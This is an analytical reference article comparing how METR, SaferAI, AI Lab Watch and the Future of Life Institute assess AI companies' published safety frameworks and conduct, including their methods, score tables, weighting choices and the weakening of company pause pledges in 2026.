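# How outside ratings of AI company safety agree and disagree

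## Company safety policies and METR's comparison of them

Several outside groups publish comparisons of how AI companies test for, limit and govern the dangers of their models. The groups work mostly from documents the companies choose to release, but their methods differ greatly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists what the companies' written safety policies have in common, while three other groups score the companies.

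The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade whole companies. The first edition came out in November 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, gives percentage scores to the same policies that METR compares. It began its ratings in 2024 and, according to FLI, last updated them in July 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that, like FLI, rates the conduct of whole companies. The site began in 2024, and he last updated it in September 2025.

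### Frameworks, system cards and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for, limit and govern severe risks from its most capable models. METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

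Most of these documents follow an if-then pattern. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. It promises to test its models for that capability and to apply stronger safeguards once a model has it.

When a company releases a new model, it publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) that reports which tests it ran on the model, what it found and what safeguards it put in place. Anthropic has recently added a third kind of document, the risk report. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each report is to cover all of Anthropic's public models and explain whether their benefits justify their risks.

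Safety frameworks spread because sixteen companies agreed to publish them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR counts four more companies that have joined since. The commitments are voluntary, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

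GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The wording of these documents therefore matters more than it did in 2023, when a company that broke its own policy risked little beyond embarrassment.

### Grader consistency and validity

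Rating a document like this can go wrong in two ways. One is low grader consistency. Grader consistency is how closely separate graders, or one grader at two different times, score the same evidence. If two people read the same framework and one gives it 20% while the other gives it 60%, the score depends more on who read it than on what the company wrote.

Now imagine that both people give the framework 60%, and would do so again next month, but the company ignores its own policy whenever a release date is near. The graders are consistent, but the score lacks validity because it doesn't measure what its makers intended, which here is how safely a company behaves.

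Consistency is fairly easy to check, since anyone can give the same evidence to another grader. Validity is much harder to check, because it requires independent information about what happens inside the company. FLI concedes that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Graders will probably agree on whether a policy contains a passage about pausing development, but they will agree much less on whether the company would really pause, which is the question people care about. METR's comparison is closer to the first kind of question, so it is a good place to start.

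### What METR compares

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* came out in August 2024 and covered the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 version covers twelve policies, adding those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Elon Musk's xAI, the coding start-up Magic, the Korean internet company Naver, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Cohere of Canada. METR looks for nine elements in each policy.

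| Element | What METR looks for | Policies that have it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access, and on the model itself, against misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment not to deploy a model while its safeguards fall short | 9 |
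| Conditions for halting development | A commitment to stop developing a model in the same situation | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | Tests that try to draw out everything a model can do, so that results do not understate it | 7 |
| Evaluation frequency | A timetable for tests before, during and after release | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 |
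| Updating the policy | A procedure for revising it | 12 |

In 2024 METR described its elements as features shared by the three policies it compared. Only three of the nine elements appear in all twelve policies in its later comparison: deployment mitigations, accountability and a procedure for updates. Some of the later policies are a different sort of document, so the change need not mean that any company's policy got worse. METR points out that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise domain-specific risks instead of focusing only on catastrophic ones.

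For each element, METR gives a definition and then quotes, company by company, the passage that supports the entry, usually with a page number. It also quotes matching passages from SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The quotations make the comparison easy to check. For example, a reader who doubts that Amazon tries to elicit its models' full capabilities can read the sentence in which Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" and decide whether that is enough.

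METR describes the companies' safety policies but does not score them or rank the companies. In *Published company policies*, its separate index of the documents, METR adds that readers should not take indexing as endorsement.

The following count of entries for each company is this reference's own calculation from METR's table. METR does not publish these totals.

| Company | Elements present, of 9 | Elements missing |
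|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, elicitation, evaluation frequency |
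| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, evaluation frequency |

The tally counts all nine elements equally, though METR never claimed they were equally important. Half of the companies tie at the maximum, including Anthropic, G42 and Meta, so the tally does not distinguish between them.

Even a yes-or-no entry takes some judgement. METR gives Naver an entry for halting deployment because Naver wrote, "We should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective". It gives Magic no such entry, but under a different element it quotes a passage in which Magic makes safeguards a condition of wide release for any model that its tests flag as dangerous. That passage is not obviously weaker than Naver's sentence. Another reviewer could reasonably have given Magic the entry, which would bring its total to 8.

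### The row on halting development

The bigger problem is that entries in the same row can differ greatly. Eight companies have an entry for halting development. Microsoft plainly promises that if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until its mitigations catch up. OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" only of models at its Critical level. In cybersecurity, for example, such a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. G42 would pause development only if its security were inadequate. If its safeguards against misuse fall short, it restricts deployment but may continue development.

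Two of the entries have much less support. NVIDIA's is based on one sentence that mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without defining when a pause would be necessary. Google DeepMind's is based on a passage about when a model poses an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment". The passage doesn't promise a pause, so the reader has to infer that work would stop if the risk were not acceptable. METR uses the same passage to support the entry for halting deployment.

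Amazon has no entry in this row because its promise covers only deployment. NVIDIA therefore looks better than Amazon here, even though Amazon commits in some detail not to deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

A pledge to pause doesn't mean much without a definite trigger, a rule for when work may resume, and someone with the authority to enforce it. It also should not have an exception so broad that it cancels the pledge. METR's readers can look for all of this in the excerpts, but the table has only one cell for it. The table also doesn't show whether a pledge is getting stronger or weaker, which became the main question in 2026.

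### The retreat from pause pledges

In July 2026 FLI reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached red lines. Anthropic's own policies show that it did.

METR's table cites Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did, and Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped it. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. It said that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic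 therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

What remains of the pledge is in an appendix on competitors. It concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and it promises a delay in two situations:

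- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

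In a third situation, a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Here the company promises a significant effort, but not necessarily a delay.

Neither promise of delay would apply if Anthropic were level with a competitor whose safeguards were poor, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe. Anthropic gives a similar situation as its reason for the change, and considers that situation likely enough to prepare for.

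Later versions soften this a little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, keeps the same conditions and also says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Similar wording first appeared in version 3.1 in April, and Anthropic called it a clarification, not a significant change of substance. The wording does not commit Anthropic to pausing in those other cases. "Weakened" is therefore accurate for Anthropic, but "voided" would go too far.

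The change made Anthropic less safe if the company would otherwise have kept its promise to pause alone. If it would never have done so, dropping the promise made the policy more honest without changing what anyone does. Readers can't tell from the policy's text which is the case, so this is an example of the problem of validity.

The evidence on the other three companies is thinner. In the body of its report, FLI attributes the point to one of the seven reviewers on its panel, who noted that OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust requirements in response to what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backslid. The report's summary presents this remark as a key finding, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* attributes it to "the reviewers". Axios also notes that FLI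 has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns.

The excerpts that METR collected in December 2025 partly support the reviewer's complaint. Google DeepMind's passage about acceptable risk fits the complaint, given that in 2024 METR described all three original frameworks as setting conditions for halting development. OpenAI and Meta are harder to judge. METR quotes unqualified instructions to halt or stop development from both companies, so any weakening must be in other clauses or later versions. FLI similarly urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing, but its recommendations to OpenAI and Meta do not mention it.

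METR's table did not reflect any of this. In June 2026, four months after version 3.0 took effect, it still cited Anthropic's version 2.2, although METR's separate index of policies now includes version 3.4. Updating the table might not change Anthropic's entry. Anthropic still writes that it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations, which is much firmer than the NVIDIA sentence that METR accepted. By that standard, Anthropic would keep its place in the row and its score of nine out of nine, even without the unconditional promise that first earned them.

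## SaferAI's percentage scores for the same policies

SaferAI's scores depend on how firm and detailed each promise is, so a company that weakens a promise can score lower while keeping its entry in METR's table. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and gives the results.

### From policy text to score

In 2025 SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and several colleagues proposed a way of managing AI risk that borrows from nuclear power, aviation and banking. Stelling and colleagues turned the proposal into 65 criteria in four dimensions:

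- Risk identification covers how a company looks for known and unknown risks, and how it works out the steps by which each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it is near the limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards against theft and misuse, evidence that the model itself is safe, and monitoring after release.
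- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the public gets to see.

Each dimension makes up a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

For each criterion, a grader compares the policy with a checklist and picks one of seven marks. A policy that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that barely mentions it gets 10%. Partial coverage with few details gets 25%, a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and a thorough one with minor gaps gets 75%. Excellent coverage gets 90%, and coverage that could hardly be better gets 100%. The steps are smaller near the bottom because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to distinguish no coverage from minimal coverage than to distinguish between middling policies.

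One governance criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic's policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, and SaferAI gave the company 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mention a related role without describing it in detail, so each got 25%. The median for the twelve companies is 0%. SaferAI combines the governance marks by weight, then averages the governance score with the scores for the other three dimensions. The average criterion makes up about 1.5% of the total, so if this one has average weight, Anthropic's 75% would add roughly one point to its overall score.

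Other criteria are harder to satisfy. To meet one of them, a company must state its risk tolerance, meaning the most harm it is willing to accept, for each kind of risk. The tolerance could be a number of deaths for biological weapons, a sum of money for cyberattacks, or even a described scenario. Every company scores below 25% on defining its tolerance, often because its policy uses words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. METR credits nine of the same policies with capability thresholds, but a threshold doesn't specify how much danger may remain once the safeguards are in place.

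SaferAI also gives a higher score for "we will" than for "we may consider", because outsiders should be able to tell in advance what the company will do. For some criteria it rewards third-party audits, since an auditor can check what a company does even if its public promises are weakly worded.

A company that writes "may" instead of "will" in its policy loses marks, even if it goes on to do everything that a bolder competitor promised. California's SB 53 gives careful lawyers a reason to avoid "will", because it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues accept this drawback because they see legal exposure as part of the accountability that a framework is supposed to provide. That is a good reason to mark a policy down, but the lower score is little evidence of how carefully the company behaves.

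The scale's higher marks refer to how thorough and mature a company's implementation appears, but SaferAI reads only the policy, which doesn't show implementation. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a policy describes the required processes, not whether those processes are well designed. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

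### The results for twelve companies

The last column of this table repeats the tally of METR's entries for comparison.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall | METR entries, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 9 |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 9 |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 9 |
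| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% | 9 |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% | 8 |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 6 |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 5 |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 7 |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% | 5 |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 4 |

The median score is 18%, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores are natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% means that its policy contains about a third of what SaferAI would want from a mature, high-risk industry, not that the company is a third as safe as it could be.

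A fairer target might be what other AI companies have already put in writing. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, according to the paper's summary. The results section gives 51%, because it lists the best achievable score for risk analysis as 28%, while the summary lists it as 39%. The higher figure is more plausible, because OpenAI already scores 28% on risk analysis, and in the other three dimensions the best achievable score is at least 13 points above the leading company's.

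Governance has the most room for improvement. A company that copied its best peers' governance practices would score 75% in this area, while the median score is 20%. Many of the missing practices are standard corporate ones. For example, seven of the twelve companies score 0% on involving internal auditors, whom other industries have employed for decades.

These percentages predate SaferAI's July 2026 update and may have changed since. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, because SaferAI finished its assessment before version 3.0 came out. Version 3.0 might score higher or lower. Stelling and colleagues worry about policies that measure risk relative to competitors, as Anthropic's remaining pause pledge now does, but its new risk reports might earn it marks for transparency.

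SaferAI helped write the policy that earned G42 third place, as the paper discloses in a footnote. G42 may well deserve its marks, since anyone can check whether the provisions are there. But SaferAI also designed the test, so G42 probably knew what the raters would look for. Neither AI Lab Watch nor FLI rates G42, so their ratings can't be used to check the result.

### How the scores compare with METR's entries

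The rank correlation between the twelve companies' numbers of METR entries and their overall SaferAI scores is about 0.89. Rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same companies, on a scale from -1 to 1. Tied companies share the average of their places, so the six with nine entries all count as 3.5th. Neither organisation publishes this correlation, but it can be calculated from the table. It is close to the maximum, because a list that matched METR's order everywhere except the ties would reach only about 0.93.

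The tally and SaferAI's scores agree mostly on which companies belong in the top half. SaferAI separates the six companies tied at nine entries in the tally, scoring them from 18% (Microsoft) to 34% (Anthropic). No company with fewer entries scores above 18%.

SaferAI's scores give more detail on oversight than METR's entries do. METR gives all twelve policies the same entry for accountability, but SaferAI's governance scores, which cover much of the same material, range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Google DeepMind gets 11%.

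In the lower half, the two methods disagree most about Magic and NVIDIA. Magic has seven entries to NVIDIA's five, but SaferAI scores Magic lower, at 11% to NVIDIA's 16%. NVIDIA's advantage is mainly in governance, where it scores 23% to Magic's 10%. Governance makes up a quarter of SaferAI's total, while accountability is only one of METR's nine elements.

This finer scale requires much more judgement. METR's reviewers must decide whether a passage is there, while SaferAI's must also decide how good it is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 marks, so readers can dispute each one.

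But the order of the leaders depends on how much each dimension counts, and we can't determine the right weights from quotations. Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI only because of governance. If we average the other three dimensions, OpenAI leads with about 33% to Anthropic's 29%, G42 falls from third to fifth, and Meta and Google DeepMind tie at 23%. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but it is hard to see why governance should count for exactly a quarter.

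### Why Meta scores above Google DeepMind

SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, but groups that rate the whole company put Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32 on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's policy goes further than Google DeepMind's on risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which a model could contribute to a disaster. It describes concrete threat scenarios and the capabilities that would enable them, and it scored 41% on this subject, the highest of any company. They also credit Meta with more detailed commitments to monitoring models after release. They write that Google DeepMind's policy relies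 more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Campos similarly said in 2025 that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies.

This explanation only partly fits the dimension scores. SaferAI singles out risk modelling and monitoring as strengths of Meta's policy. Risk modelling is part of risk identification, where Meta leads Google DeepMind by only one point, and monitoring is part of risk treatment, where Meta trails by seven. Meta's overall lead comes from risk analysis (27% to 21%) and governance (15% to 11%). Google DeepMind's discretionary language may explain some of that lead, but Meta's two strengths can't explain much of it.

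The lead is also very small. If risk treatment counted twice as much as each of the other dimensions, Google DeepMind would be ahead by about half a point. Changing a few marks on individual criteria could also put it ahead. I would treat the two policies as roughly level, which leaves open why the companies are so far apart elsewhere.

Most of that gap comes from evidence outside the policies. Google DeepMind leads Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories. Its lead is largest in risk assessment, which concerns the testing of models (29% to Meta's 1%), and in support for safety research (56% to 28%). Given their weights, these two categories account for about 70% of the gap between the companies, and the two policies contain little information about either.

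The Future of Life Institute (FLI) index is a good test of this explanation because one of its six domains covers only safety frameworks and uses SaferAI's criteria. In July 2025, FLI scored Google DeepMind at 1.76 and Meta at 1.06 overall, but gave both a D+ for their frameworks. A year later, Google DeepMind got a C for its framework and Meta got a C-, the smallest difference between them in any domain. FLI's reviewers therefore also rate the two companies almost equally when they grade only the policies.

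None of this shows that Meta is the more careful company. Stelling and colleagues point out that their method can underrate a company with strong internal practices but little documentation, and overrate one that promises a lot but doesn't follow through. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

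### The change of scope after 2024

Google DeepMind might have done better under SaferAI's original method. The first edition, in October 2024, was based on everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers. Chow (2024) reported the results for TIME in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. SaferAI gave six companies grades out of 5 and put Anthropic first with 2.2, which it called "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and it gave xAI 0. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI reserved "strong" for grades above 4.

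By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the next edition, SaferAI was scoring only frameworks against the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues defend the change by arguing that a framework is a standing commitment, while a paper or system card may describe something the company did once. They add that the old method could favour companies that publish a lot, and that system cards vary too much to score consistently, even between models from the same company.

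These are sensible reasons, but the change makes it hard to compare the two editions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the two companies became less careful, because a company could lose marks without changing anything it did. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for, in 2022 research. Under the new rules, Anthropic gets no marks for that research unless its framework also commits it to the practice.

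The criteria and the scale also changed, so converting Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 into 44% and comparing it with 34% would be misleading. SaferAI would have to score the 2024 policies by the 2025 method to find out how much of the fall was real.

Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that readers can track companies over time, but this can be true only from the 2025 edition onwards. Within that edition, a change in score is easier to interpret. For example, the final version of xAI's framework, from August 2025, left out specific capability thresholds that the draft contained, and a score based only on frameworks can reflect that loss.

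## AI Lab Watch and the FLI index, which rate the whole company

Unlike SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and FLI count tests, research and much else that a company does or publishes, as well as its written policies. Zach Stein-Perlman decided alone how much each part of AI Lab Watch should count, and he published the weights. FLI instead gives its evidence to a panel of experts, and each expert decides what matters most.

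### AI Lab Watch's seven categories

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, announced in May that he had rebuilt his 2024 site from scratch. The new version lists actions that companies can take against extreme risks, sorts them into seven categories and collects public information on who has taken them. Stein-Perlman weights each category by how important it currently is for safety and by how much the criteria in it reveal. These are AI Lab Watch's scores as of July 13, 2025:

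| Category | What a company should do | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Safety research | Publish work on extreme risks and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
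| Misuse | Prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse by customers | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Extreme security | Prepare to protect models from the most capable attackers | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | Report incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
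| **Total** | | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

Anyone can check the totals by multiplying each category score by its weight and adding the results. Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment, with a weight of 0.27, adds 11.9 points, and its 68% for safety research, with a weight of 0.14, adds 9.5. The other five categories add about 6 points together, for a total of just under 27.5, which rounds to 27%.

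More than three quarters of Anthropic's points therefore come from two categories that carry 41% of the weight. Scheming and extreme security together carry a third of the weight, but no company scores above 8% in either, so they add at most 2.3 points to anyone's total. They lower every company's score but do little to separate the companies, so testing and research affect the ranking more than their weights alone would indicate.

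Readers can also use the published table to try other weights. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, so the top three would keep their order. Meta and xAI would tie at 4.4%. Their scores are identical in five categories. In the other two, Meta got 28% for safety research and zero for information sharing, while xAI got zero for research and 28% for information sharing. Meta is ahead only because Stein-Perlman gives research a weight of 14% and information sharing a weight of 8%. A reader who gave information sharing more weight than research would put xAI ahead.

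### Are the percentages guesswork?

Stein-Perlman writes on AI Lab Watch that the weights and the scores on particular criteria are "largely judgment calls", and that he endorses the words more than the numbers. In a comment on his announcement, Anders Lindström asked him to drop the percentages, saying it was silly to give a score based on guesswork. Other readers mostly disagreed, so Lindström asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but nobody in the thread answered.

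Stein-Perlman did reply when another commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site had so many numbers if its author didn't feel great about them. He wrote that the numbers were "much better than nothing" and much better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious design would lose real information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find the interesting content, which is usually where scores vary most or are unusually high or low.

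This is a reasonable defence of having numbers, but it leaves Lindström's question open. OpenAI got exactly 37% for safety research, which presumably means it earned 37% of the credit available for the actions on Stein-Perlman's list. It doesn't mean OpenAI does 37% of the research that safety requires, since nobody knows how much that is. The scores are more useful for comparing companies, but only when the gaps are large. Anthropic's lead over Meta, 27% to 5%, would remain after many small changes to individual judgements, but Meta's lead over xAI disappears with equal weights.

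The AI Lab Watch scores are also getting old. According to a notice on the site, Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025, though he may return or hand it to someone else. In his last scores, Meta and xAI had both risen from 1% to 6% in risk assessment. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause five months after he stopped, so the scores don't account for that change.

### How FLI turns evidence into grades

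FLI has kept going. Its July 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 criteria, which FLI calls indicators, in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 criteria) covers the tests a company ran on its current models, who outside the company was able to test them, and rewards for people who find flaws.
- Current harms (9) covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, the marking of AI-generated content, serious incidents and military use.
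- Safety frameworks (4) covers the published policy.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, public statements about risk and lobbying.

This scope is much wider than AI Lab Watch's. Stein-Perlman concentrates on extreme risks and has no category for privacy, company structure or lobbying, but he gives 12% of his total to security against the most capable attackers. FLI doesn't grade companies on what they spend to protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. When evidence is scarce, AI Lab Watch tends to give every company a score near zero and FLI tends to leave the subject out, so readers can't learn from either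 which company has the best security.

FLI's staff begin with public material: system cards, research papers, policies, news reports and benchmark results. They also send each company a survey about things companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing policies, arrangements with outside testers and internal use of new models. Five of the nine companies answered the survey for the 2026 edition. The staff then arrange everything in a grading sheet for each domain, with links to the sources.

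FLI's July 2025 sheet on risk assessment shows the kind of evidence reviewers work from. In the row on biological and chemical weapons, FLI lists more than ten tests for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and cites the system card pages that describe them. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, it notes that the company reported tests designed by experts but gave no details or numerical results. For xAI's Grok 3, the entry is "None". Facts like these are hard to dispute, but a reviewer still has to decide how much credit an undocumented test deserves.

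Each reviewer reads the sheets and gives every company a letter grade for the whole domain. The scale is absolute, so a company doesn't earn a good grade just by beating its competitors. FLI converts the letters into grade points, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

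The second average means FLI does fix some weights, since every domain counts for a sixth of the total. Within a domain, reviewers choose how to weight the criteria. In July 2025 one of them emphasised risk treatment and governance when grading safety frameworks, because they thought understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. Another reviewer could just as reasonably have put more weight on how well a company identifies risks.

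If a reviewer weighted the criteria within each domain equally, a company's legal structure would make up about 4% of its overall score, and its willingness to publish system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) would make up less than 2%. Legal structure would count for more only because its domain has fewer criteria. FLI doesn't say that it matters more than twice as much as publishing system prompts.

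FLI assigns reviewers the domains they know best, so not every reviewer grades every domain. This should improve the grades, but fewer people decide each one. In December 2025, FLI required at least three reviewers for a domain score. With three reviewers, one person changing a grade from C to D would lower the company's domain score by 0.33 and its overall score by almost 0.06. The gap between fourth and fifth place in that edition was 0.05.

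One person's eccentric opinion affects a panel's rating less than it would a single rater's. But a reader who dislikes Stein-Perlman's weights can replace them in a spreadsheet, while outsiders can't redo FLI's calculation, because its reviewers don't state their weights and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential.

### Results from four editions

The first edition's report is dated December 11, 2024, although FLI's website lists it under November. The table gives the overall scores of the five companies that appear in every FLI edition and in AI Lab Watch's July 2025 table.

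| Edition | Criteria | Reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 7 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| July 2025 | 33 | 6 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| July 2026 | 37 | 7 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

All five companies scored higher in the second edition than in the first, some by a lot. It is hard to tell how much of this was real progress, because FLI also replaced many of the criteria and changed the panel. Only four reviewers have served on all four panels: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell.

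FLI also changed how it treats the survey. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) lowered a company's grade in the transparency domain by one step if the company chose not to engage with the survey. A step is worth about 0.3, so the penalty lowered the overall score by about 0.05. OpenAI declined to take part in 2024 and answered in 2025, and its score rose from 1.32 to 2.10, but the penalty is too small to explain that rise. Later editions treat answering the survey as one criterion among several, and reviewers decide how much it counts.

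The last three editions are easier to compare because FLI kept most of the criteria. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the top three companies stayed in the same order and their scores barely moved. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but that put it below 2.3, the minimum for a C+. FLI now gives it a C in the scorecard but still a C+ in the text of the same report.

Anthropic's total held steady, but all six of its domain grades changed between those two editions. Risk assessment fell from B to C+, for example, while safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The higher frameworks grade is surprising, and misleading on its own, because Anthropic had meanwhile dropped its unconditional promise to pause. One reviewer complained that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". But the panel also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and noted its provisions for outside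 review. Apparently these merits outweighed the weaker pledge, or the newer panel was more generous.

### Why the two ratings reversed Meta and xAI

In July 2025 FLI ranked xAI above Meta, while AI Lab Watch ranked them in the opposite order. Timing can't explain much of this, because FLI's reviewers finished on July 9, four days before the date on Stein-Perlman's table. FLI published its domain scores with decimals in that edition, so readers can see where the difference arose.

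| FLI domain, July 2025 | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 1.00 |
| Current harms | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Existential safety | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| Information sharing | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| **Overall** | **1.23** | **1.06** |

xAI led in only two domains, but by enough to outweigh Meta's lead in three others. In information sharing, FLI and AI Lab Watch agreed. FLI's reviewers credited xAI for publishing its system prompts and for answering the survey, which Meta had not done. They marked Meta down because its leaders publicly played down extreme risks. Stein-Perlman gave xAI 28% in his own category for sharing information and gave Meta nothing.

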